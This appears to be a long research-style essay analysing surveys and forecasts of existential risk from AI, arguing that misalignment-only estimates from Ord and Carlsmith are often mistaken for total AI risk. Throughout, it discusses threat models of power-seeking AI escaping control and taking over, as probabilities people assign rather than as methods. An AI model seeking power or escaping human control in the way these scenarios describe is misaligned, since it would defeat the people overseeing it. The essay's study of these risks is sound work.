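A catastrophe caused by humanity's inability to control its AI systems is also caused by AI advances, so it counts towards both the control question and the general question. A plague that terrorists design with an obedient AI counts only towards the general one. A person who answered 10% to the control question and 5% to the general one would therefore be contradicting themselves. Subtracting the control median from the general median to find the risk from misuse, war and everything else gives minus 5%.

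Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. AI Impacts noted in 2022 that the narrower event is "necessarily less probable" and suggested two explanations for its higher estimate, random noise and the vividness of the wording. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, called the higher figure "weirdly more".

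### Why the narrow figure came out higher

In 2022, the gap between the two groups' means could reasonably be put down to chance. It was 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7, and two groups with identical views would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. The 2023 groups were much larger, and their means differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. A gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The low response rate can't explain the gap either, because AI Impacts divided people at random after they had agreed to take part.

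The medians make the gap look bigger than it is. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% with nothing in between. In the October 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 47% of those who saw the general question in 2023 gave at least 10%, against 51% of those who saw the control question. That small difference crosses 50%, which is enough to double the median. The mean was only about a fifth higher for the control question.

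That still leaves a higher estimate for the narrower question. AI Impacts mentions the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Someone might put the chance of a fire in their building this year at 1%, but give 2% if asked about a fire started by a neighbor leaving a pan of oil on the stove. The question about "human inability to control" AI similarly suggests how the outcome could happen, while the one about "future AI advances" doesn't. The 100-year limit narrows the question without suggesting a cause, and the mean fell to 14.4%, as it should, though the drop is small enough to be chance.

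The researchers may also have understood "control" more broadly than an alignment researcher would. If a government fails to keep a powerful model away from terrorists, an ordinary reader could call that an inability to control AI, and would then count misuse under the narrow question. Alignment vocabulary is not widely known, even among AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis about power-seeking that Carlsmith's argument relies on. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent gave less than an even chance. So a researcher who answered 10% to the control question may not have been thinking of AI systems seizing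 power.

Another possibility is that some people took the inability to control AI as given and estimated only how likely it was to end in extinction, which would have raised their answers. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Changing the question's format made a larger difference than changing the cause. Nearly all the respondents in 2023 also answered a question in which they had to assume that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans will exist. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, against 16.2% for the general question. It should have been at least about as high, because extinction is only one extremely bad outcome and the assumption removes the chance that such AI never arrives. (The exception would be extinction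 caused by less capable AI.) A random subset of the same respondents answered the general question, so differences between respondents can't explain much of the gap. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowered the number.

These surveys can't measure how much of the risk researchers attribute to misalignment. Changing the question format shifted the estimates by 7 points, and the estimate for one cause was 3 points higher than the estimate for all causes, when it should have been no higher.

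### Quoting the 5% and the 10%

In the *FAQ* about its methods, AI Impacts concludes from the three versions that if one random group gives at least 5% to a limited version of the risk, the researchers as a whole presumably think the unlimited risk is at least 5%. The same reasoning applied to the control question would put the unlimited risk at 10% or more, but the people asked directly about the unlimited risk said 5%. All the answers are consistent with "at least 5%", but they don't give an exact total.

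Journalists and essayists have sometimes reported the estimate for one cause without naming the cause. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that over 700 academics and researchers had taken the 2022 survey, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems. The wording and the number match the question about failure to control AI, which 162 people answered. Because the essay didn't mention failure of control, readers would take the 10% for an estimate of total AI risk. The survey's median for total risk was 5%, so the essay made that estimate look higher than it was.

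Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* makes a different mistake when it states that 5% of experts in the 2016 survey predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. The 5% was the probability that the median expert gave to such an outcome. Half of the experts put it at 5% or higher, and most of those presumably still thought it unlikely.

Other answers show that the researchers did not consider misuse negligible. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues report that 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Two other scenarios involved powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, and fewer people expressed extreme concern about each of these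 than about either misuse scenario. This ranking fits poorly with the idea that loss of control makes up nearly all of the danger. But people may have rated a scenario highly because it was likely rather than because it was terrible, and a government could use AI to oppress its population for thirty years without causing an existential catastrophe, so the ratings can't be used to work out what share of a 5% risk to assign to dictators.

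The outcome a survey question asks about may also affect which causes people think of. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much for disempowerment, and suggests that the two words may bring different causes to mind. For example, "extinction" might make a reader think of a virus, and "disempowerment" of a police state. Dropping either word from the question could therefore change which causes people counted as well as which outcomes.

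### Two questions about alignment

Rob Bensinger told Carlsmith in April 2021 that Carlsmith's estimate was too low. The next month, Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 (38%) replied. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* gives the two questions, which both asked how likely it was that the future would turn out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. One asked about this happening because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and the other about it happening because AI systems were not doing or optimizing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

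The median answer was 20% to the research question and 30% to the question about AI systems' behavior. The means were about 30% and 40%. The same people answered both questions, so the numbers are directly comparable. It makes sense that the answers to the behavior question were higher, because it covers cases that the research question doesn't. Suppose a company knows how to align its system but skips the work to beat a rival to market, and the system takes over. More research would not have prevented that, but the system still did something its makers didn't want.

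Both figures concern alignment failure, so neither is an estimate of total AI risk. The behavior question, for example, excludes a dictator whose AI systems do exactly what they are told. The 10-point difference between the medians comes from two ways of counting misalignment and does not measure how much misuse, war or power concentration would add.

The outcome Bensinger asked about is also very broad. It has no end date and would include pleasant futures that fall far short of what was possible, so the figures are higher than they would be for extinction alone, even among people who agree about how hard alignment is.

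### How one catastrophe would divide among causes

The survey that comes closest to measuring the missing share is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied, a rate of 56%. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, whatever the cause, and got a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. They also told people to suppose that such a catastrophe had happened, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

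- A single superintelligent system with hostile goals quickly takes over.
- Many AI systems that have learned to seek influence eventually escape human control.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and gradually steer the world away from what people value.
- AI developments make a war between humans more likely or more destructive.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
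- Something else happens.

The respondents disagreed widely, but on average they considered the five named scenarios roughly equally likely. Two of the five, war and misuse, are not misalignment scenarios, so a misalignment-only estimate would miss about two-fifths of the risk that these researchers assigned to a named scenario. An estimate as narrow as Carlsmith's, which covers only power-seeking AI, could miss about three-fifths, because AI systems that pursue measurable goals may not seek power.

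The "something else" category makes misalignment's share of the total less certain. If that category gets a fifth of the total and the other five split the rest equally, each of the five gets 16%. War and misuse then account for 32% of the total, and the three kinds of misalignment for 48%. Someone who put the risk from misalignment at 5% and divided the total this way would have a total risk of a little over 10%. Misalignment's share in this example is close to Hilton's even split and to the ratio between Christiano's two figures.

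But these are averages of respondents' percentages, so multiplying them by an average total can give the wrong risk for each cause. For example, one respondent might put total AI risk at 2% and attribute 80% of it to war and misuse, while another puts the total at 50% and attributes 10% of it to them. Their average total is 26%, and on average they attribute 45% to war and misuse. Multiplying these gives a risk from war and misuse of nearly 12%, but the two respondents' actual estimates of that risk are 1.6% and 5%, which average 3.3%. If the people most worried about AI are mostly worried about misalignment, as seems likely, the survey's average split overstates how much war and misuse add to the average total.

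The scenarios can also overlap. If two countries went to war over an AI system that had been manipulating both of them, respondents could reasonably have assigned that to war or to misalignment. Jonas Schuett, one of the three people who ran the survey, acknowledges in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that the scenarios were not clearly mutually exclusive.

Comparing this survey with Bensinger's raises the same puzzle as the AI Impacts questions. Both surveys went to people who work on AI risk, and both asked about an outcome about as bad as Ord's existential catastrophe. Yet the median for misalignment in Bensinger's survey was 30%, three times the median for all causes combined in this one. One of the people who ran this survey pointed out that, based on the questions, its results should have been higher than Bensinger's.

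A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, the post with Bensinger's findings, was puzzled by a similar gap between those findings and a survey from about 2008. The earlier respondents gave lower estimates, but they had estimated only the chance of extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. The commenter thought this narrower question was unlikely to explain the difference. The proposed explanations were noise, people with lower estimates being more likely to state them publicly, and the influence of knowing that Bensinger was asking. With 44 replies in one survey and 75 in the other, who chose to answer could easily have affected the results more than which causes the question covered.

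### Surveys since 2025

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon". More recent surveys by others have asked for either the total risk or a breakdown by cause, but not both.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to an adapted version of the general question. Before the event, the mean was 50.5% and the median was in the 40 to 60% range. The question included an added note about AI development being "unimpeded", so the answers are partly forecasts for a world that does little to prevent disaster. People who attend a discussion of AI risk are also likely to be more worried than most. The audience was not asked separately about misalignment, so there is no misalignment-only figure for comparison.

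The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers suggested that existential risk was not their main concern. That is compatible with the 5% median from AI Impacts, because a researcher can think there is a 1 in 20 chance of extinction and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. An open question avoids suggesting a cause to respondents, but the answers don't provide a probability for any cause.

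*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 study of 272 experts, gives a separate estimate for each of many risks, including competition between developers and the centralization of power. Each estimate is the average probability that the risk would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. For AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm, it was 21.5%. The description of that risk mentions malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunction together, so the estimate doesn't separate misuse from misalignment where the distinction matters most. Catastrophic harm is also a much lower bar than existential catastrophe.

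A survey would settle the matter if it asked each person for a total and then had the same person divide it among causes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) comes close, but its respondents are language models. The researchers gave them the general question from AI Impacts word for word, then asked them to choose the most likely primary cause from malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AI. Even with human respondents, asking for a single cause would lose most of the information. Someone who attributes 40% of the risk to rogue AI and 20% to each of the other three would choose rogue AI, and the results would not show that they attribute most of the risk to the other causes.

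## Forecasters given the same question and a different one

Writers on AI risk often say that superforecasters estimate a far lower risk than Ord and Carlsmith do. They usually cite a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. Ord's 10% is 26 times as high and Carlsmith's 5% is 13 times as high, but the tournament asked about different causes, a different outcome and a different period. In a separate exercise, superforecasters estimated the probabilities of Carlsmith's own premises, which shows how much of the gap remains when the question is the same.

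### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts on particular risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone forecast again after a second round of debate.

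Nobody will be able to check a forecast about 2100 for decades. For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those who did this accurately. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
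| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The people who best predicted others' answers were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, though that group had only five people. Hadshar warns that superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so they may be good at guessing each other's views without being better at predicting the future.

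The extinction question was how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. It didn't limit the cause to misaligned AI, and the teams considered other causes. In explaining their forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity, one team worried that armed forces would adopt AI they didn't understand and that this could lead to nuclear war. Another included the use of quite limited AI systems in already dangerous areas, such as nuclear material and pathogens.

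### Wider on cause, narrower on outcome

The tournament's question differs from Ord's and Carlsmith's in three ways:

| Estimate | Cause | Outcome | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | AI, with no stated limit | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 |
| Ord | Unaligned AI, on the most likely reading | Existential catastrophe, even if people survive | 2120 |
| Carlsmith | Misaligned, power-seeking AI | Existential catastrophe, even if people survive | 2070 |

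The tournament's figure should be higher than an estimate for misaligned AI alone because its causes include terrorists and warring states, but lower because it covers a narrower outcome. Its end date gives AI thirty more years than Carlsmith allowed and twenty fewer than Ord did. A reader can't tell from the 0.38% alone which of these effects is largest.

The narrow outcome probably affected the forecasts a lot. Several teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the last few thousand people. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another thought an AI would no more bother to exterminate remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than raccoons. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will kill everyone, but not that it will take over. If an AI ruled the world and left the villagers alone, Ord and Carlsmith would count that as an existential catastrophe, but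 the answer to the tournament's question would be no.

Hadshar's post lists Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates next to the tournament's and explains the differences in footnotes. One footnote calls Ord's definition "strictly broader" than the tournament's. Ord's definition does include more outcomes, but his estimate for AI covers fewer causes.

### The superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, arranged a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, to review his report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom were also AI experts, gave their probabilities without consulting each other. They later debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Good Judgment took the median of everyone's last forecast in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking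 AI an existential risk?"* reports the results:

| Premise, in short | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
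| 5. Nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought it twice as likely as he did that people would be able to build APS systems, would have an incentive to do so, and would find safe ones much harder to build. They were more optimistic about what would happen next, especially about the fifth premise. Even after a trillion-dollar disaster, they gave AI a 1 in 20 chance of taking over, while Carlsmith gave it 2 in 5.

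The product of the forecasters' median estimates for the six premises is 0.2%, but when they directly estimated the probability that all six were true, the median was 1%. The two figures can differ because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. In the first round, the product of the medians was about 0.9%, higher than the median direct estimate of 0.3%.

One AI expert gave an overall probability of catastrophe of 15%, but the expert's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The expert may have included AI catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, or may have found it hard to keep six conditional probabilities consistent. Good Judgment had asked the reviewers about this problem, the multiple-stage fallacy, which Bensinger had raised with Carlsmith. Five of the 21 superforecasters gave overall figures of 5% or more, and another answered "20% or around 0%".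 The superforecasters' answers therefore differed from one another by more than their median differed from Carlsmith's estimate.

### How much of the gap is left

Carlsmith's 5% is 13 times the tournament's figure, which answered a different question. When superforecasters answered the same question as Carlsmith, his figure was five times their direct estimate and about 25 times the product of their medians. The gap on the same question was therefore smaller by a factor of about 2.6 using the direct estimate, but larger using the product. By either measure, differences in scope don't explain most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Even the factor of 2.6 may not be due to the wording, because the two exercises also used different groups and methods.

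Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% is at least ten times the forecasters' 1%, although it isn't limited to cases where all six premises hold.

The disagreement over the sixth premise is partly about what counts as a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that the permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting. Without that premise, the superforecasters' remaining probabilities multiply to 0.5% and Carlsmith's to 5.4%, about a tenfold difference. The gap may be smaller if the superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% is more reliable. If they assumed the same 40% in making that estimate, it implies about a 2.5% chance of humanity losing power, roughly half of Carlsmith's figure.

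In one case, the apparent disagreement comes almost entirely from asking different questions. Hadshar's post puts Carlsmith's 14% for the first four premises in the same row as the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith's figure is more than six times as high, but his fourth premise concerns a trillion dollars of damage, which might not kill anyone. Superforecasters who estimated the same four premises gave about 10%.

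A rougher comparison is possible with Ord. Good Judgment also asked how likely it was that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI, assuming that AGI existed by 2070. The median was 6%. The nearest equivalent in Ord's calculation is his 20%. The same superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070, so their unconditional figure is about

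0.4 × 0.06 = 2.4%

Ord's 10% is about four times this estimate and 26 times the tournament's figure. Scope may therefore explain more of the apparent disagreement with Ord than with Carlsmith. But the superforecasters' estimate extends eighty years past Ord's, so they would presumably have given a lower figure for the period to 2120.

The 6% also suggests that estimates depend more on which outcomes count than on which causes count. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2200 at 3%, again assuming AGI by 2070. That question counted extinction from any cause, even a nuclear war unrelated to AI. Good Judgment's question covered fewer causes but more outcomes, and the estimate was twice as high. This is only weak evidence, because the forecasters and the definitions of AGI may have differed.

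Carlsmith says the results have lowered his estimate only a little. The reviewers' written arguments didn't persuade him, and he isn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

### Separating misuse from loss of control

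A participant in the 2022 tournament commented on Carlsmith's post that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own group. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and much more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they chose 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned about AI. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

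The participants also gave separate estimates for different causes and outcomes:

| Event | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 170 |
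| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The two groups disagreed much less about misuse than about AI acting without human intent. The skeptics' three median estimates for extinction add up to about 0.06%, half of it from misuse. The concerned group's add up to about 15.5%, about a thirtieth of it from misuse. If other superforecasters divide the risk as these skeptics do, their figures for total AI risk overstate the risk they see from misaligned AI. Comparing those figures with Ord's makes the disagreement about misalignment look smaller than it is. These shares are rough because medians don't add up exactly and each group had only 11 people.

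The gap between the skeptics and the concerned group shrinks from a factor of 170 to less than five when the question also includes events such as the population falling by half or average well-being dropping below 4 out of 10. But many of these events would not be existential catastrophes under Ord's definition. The skeptics even gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100.

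Rosenberg and colleagues also define "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than Ord. An outcome counts only if humanity goes extinct, or if its population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Billions of people living permanently under AI rule in a rich economy would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to see AI takeover as more likely relative to catastrophe in this sense. Under Ord's or Carlsmith's definition, that change of mind might not have been a reason to lower the forecast.

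A deadline of 2100 also leaves out most of the risk the skeptics estimated, but very little of the concerned group's. The skeptics put 20 percentage points of their risk between 2200 and 3023, while the concerned group put only one point there and 35 before 2100. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the skeptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

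Part of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how to make predictions in general. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no historical examples. Another replied that this was probably the explanation, but that a long argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough.

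### Newer forecasts

In 2024, a user called lbiii posted the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* on the forecasting site Metaculus. Seventy-six people have made forecasts, and the overall forecast stands at 2%. That is about five times the tournament superforecasters' median for the same outcome and somewhat below the AI experts' 3%. The forecast isn't divided among causes, so it can't be converted into a figure for misaligned AI.

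The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored much higher than forecasters had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

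This is a reason to give the 0.38% less weight, but it explains little of the disagreement with Carlsmith. The superforecasters who reviewed his report thought APS systems were more likely by 2070 than he did. Even if they had put that probability at 100%, the product of their medians would have risen only from 0.21% to 0.26%.

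## What the mistake does to comparisons

Nobody can work out Ord's or Carlsmith's total AI risk from the one figure each of them published. But a forecaster who gives a figure for every cause sets limits on the total. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a catastrophe from misalignment, 4% to one from misuse and 6% to one from power concentration, all by the same date, and ignores every other danger from AI.

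This forecaster's total is at least 10%, because every misalignment catastrophe is also an AI catastrophe. It is at most 20%, the sum of the three figures. A total of 10% would mean that misuse and power concentration never cause a catastrophe unless misalignment does too. A total of 20% would mean that no two of the three ever happen together. If the causes are independent, so that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, the total is

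1 − (0.90 × 0.96 × 0.94) ≈ 18.8%

Anyone who quotes the 10% as the total misses nearly half of that risk.

### Why the causes are not independent

All three dangers depend on how far AI advances. Suppose there is an even chance that AI never becomes powerful enough for any of them. To keep the overall figures at 10%, 4% and 6%, the risks in the other half of futures must be 20%, 8% and 12%. The total is then

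0.5 × [1 − (0.80 × 0.92 × 0.88)] ≈ 17.6%

This is lower than 18.8% because the catastrophes now occur more often in the same futures. A race between countries would have a similar effect, since it would leave less time to test systems for hidden goals and to keep dangerous ones away from terrorists. Something outside AI could cause the race. *Compound existential risk*, an encyclopedia-style entry on dangers that combine, gives the example of climate change, which may be a small existential risk in itself but could raise international tensions and so start an AI race.

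Other connections raise the total towards 20%. For example, would-be dictators have the most to gain if alignment goes well. An existential catastrophe also tends to happen only once, so if a misaligned system kills everyone in 2050, nobody can seize power in 2060.

Public health has the same problem of double counting when one event has two causes. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths from different risk* (2023) explains that smoking, air pollution and obesity can all contribute to one person's death, so adding up the deaths from each gives too many. For AI, the total is probably still much nearer 20% than 10%, because a total of 10% would require a misaligned system behind every terrorist's virus and every permanent dictatorship.

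### Comparing two people

Suppose Maya puts the risk from misalignment alone at 10%, and Tom puts the risk from all AI causes at 15%. Tom's estimate for misalignment is higher than Maya's only if misalignment makes up more than two-thirds of his total. Maya's total is higher than Tom's if other causes add more than 5 percentage points to her estimate.

Tom could therefore give the larger number and still be less worried than Maya about both misalignment and AI as a whole. If his 15% is made up of 6 points for misalignment and 9 for everything else, and Maya's other figures match the invented forecaster's, then she puts the risk from misalignment at 10% to his 6%, and the total risk from AI at 18.8% to his 15%.

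People who know about the problem sometimes compare such figures anyway. One commenter on Bensinger's *existential risk from ai survey results*, who kept a database of published estimates, warned that most of them "aren't directly comparable" and then called the survey's answers "notably higher" than Carlsmith's and Ord's. The commenter noted that Carlsmith covered only one type of scenario, and only until 2070. The survey asked only about alignment failure, so its answers aren't higher because they include misuse. A reader who mistook Ord's 10% for total AI risk would think the gap was even larger, because Ord's figure for misalignment would then have to be below 10%.

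### Comparing AI with pandemics

Whether AI is a greater danger than engineered pandemics can depend on how AI-designed pathogens are classified. Someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 4% from misaligned AI and 5% from engineered pandemics, with AI-designed pathogens accounting for 2 of those 5 percentage points. For simplicity, this example assumes that no two of these catastrophes happen together.

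| Where AI-designed pathogens go | AI | Engineered pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pandemics | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Under AI | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| Under both | 6% | 5% | 11% |

Pandemics rank first in the top row and AI ranks first in the other two, although this person's beliefs are the same in all three. The sum in the bottom row is also 2 points too high. This mistake is easy to make when the two figures come from different specialists, each of whom reasonably includes the pathogen.

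AI is the largest risk in Ord's table whether or not AI-designed pathogens count as AI risk. The table has 10% for unaligned AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics, a ratio of 3. If half of the pandemic risk came from AI-designed pathogens and he moved that half to the AI row, the figures would be 11.7% and 1.7%, a ratio of 7.

The ratio matters because Ord recommends dividing the world's effort in proportion to each risk, at least when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce. On the imaginary person's figures, a $90 million budget would give AI $40 million if the pathogens count as pandemic risk and $60 million if they count as AI risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a challenge to find faults in influential texts, objects that Ord doesn't justify this rule and that its original source offers it only as a conjecture. The critique also argues that some risks are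 plainly easier to work on than others. Scientists understand biological risks fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, while nobody has a precise account of how an AI disaster would unfold.

Measures against biological risks can also reduce the risk from an AI-designed virus, whichever row that risk is counted in. For instance, screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder for terrorists to build the virus, while alignment research might do nothing to stop them. It is safer to ask how many percentage points of risk each measure would remove than to divide money between "AI" and "pandemics".

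The same applies to an AI-backed dictatorship, which Ord probably counts under "other" risks. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird asks whether people should move their careers and donations towards these "other" risks, because Ord considers them, together, about twenty times as dangerous as nuclear war. Aird also thought dystopias probably deserved more attention than they were getting. Someone who wanted to prevent an AI-backed dictatorship and used Ord's AI estimate to judge the size of that risk would probably be using the wrong estimate.

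### Comparing fifty years with a hundred

Ord's 10% covers a hundred years, and Carlsmith's first estimate, 5%, covers about fifty. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through fifty years is the square root of the chance of getting through a hundred. Ord's figure for fifty years is then

1 − 0.9<sup>50/100</sup> ≈ 5.1%

Carlsmith's six premises also multiply to 5.1%. On this method, Ord and Carlsmith nearly agreed in 2021, though many readers would take Ord to be twice as worried. Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% by 2070 would be over 19% for a full century, so by 2022 he was more worried than Ord.

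Despite the agreement in 2021, Carlsmith also thought dangerous AI was more likely and would arrive sooner than Ord expected, but that humanity had a better chance of surviving it. Ord reached his 10% from a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance of losing control of it. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they were. The difference is partly because an APS system can be much less capable than the AI Ord had in mind.

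A constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption. No AI in 2020 could have taken over the world, so the risk that year was close to zero. The risk should rise as AI systems become capable of taking over, and fall again if people learn to control them. If four-fifths of Ord's risk came before 2070, his figure for the first fifty years would be 8%, well above Carlsmith's 5%. If only a fifth did, his figure would be 2%, well below Carlsmith's.

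Over longer periods, the assumption gives results that hardly anyone would accept. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, estimates P(doom) over a few thousand years. A 10% risk of catastrophe per century compounds to 88% over two thousand years.

Ord can't believe that the risk is constant either, since he considers the present an unusually dangerous period that humanity could leave behind. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that, on a range of assumptions, a high estimate of existential risk weakens the case for reducing it. If the total risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 every century, humanity would on average survive only five more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe in this one would gain relatively little. The case is much stronger if a short dangerous period, a "time of perils", is followed by a long safe one. But converting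 a hundred-year figure into a fifty-year one then requires knowing when the dangerous period falls.

### Comparing one year with another

A series of estimates can rise even if nobody changes their mind. For example, ten people might all put the risk from misalignment at 5% and total AI risk at 10% from 2020 to 2026. In 2020 an interviewer asks all of them about misalignment, and the average is 5%. In 2023 the interviewer asks half of them about misalignment and half about total AI risk, and the average is 7.5%. In 2026 the interviewer asks all of them about total AI risk, and the average is 10%. A chart of the three averages would make it look as if fear of AI had doubled in six years.

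Changes in the outcome or the period can, in the same way, make risk estimates appear to fall when they haven't. Christiano's headline figure in 2023 was 50% for any kind of irreversible mistake within ten years. In November 2026 it was 10% for a takeover within one year. A chart of headline figures would show a fall of four-fifths, even though he had more than doubled his one-year estimate since September.

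The general question in the AI Impacts surveys is better for comparisons over time because its wording stayed the same. The answers to it barely changed between 2022 and 2023.

### What remains if someone solves alignment

Treating a misalignment-only estimate as the total also implies that solving alignment would remove all the risk from AI. The *Precipice* critique comes close to this in one sentence. To illustrate how to compare risks, it supposes a 1 in 6 chance of extinction from "rogue AI" and a 1 in 100,000 chance from an asteroid. It concludes that "reducing AI x-risk to zero" is at least 17,000 times as valuable as doing the same for asteroids. This conclusion covers all AI risk, although the probability is only for rogue AI. It still holds as a rough minimum, because removing every AI danger is worth at least as much as removing one. The mistake does more harm in planning, where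 someone might fund alignment research and expect it to eliminate all AI risk.

For the invented forecaster, a great deal would be left over. If researchers solved alignment completely and the other two risks stayed the same, the total would fall from 18.8% to

1 − (0.96 × 0.94) ≈ 9.8%

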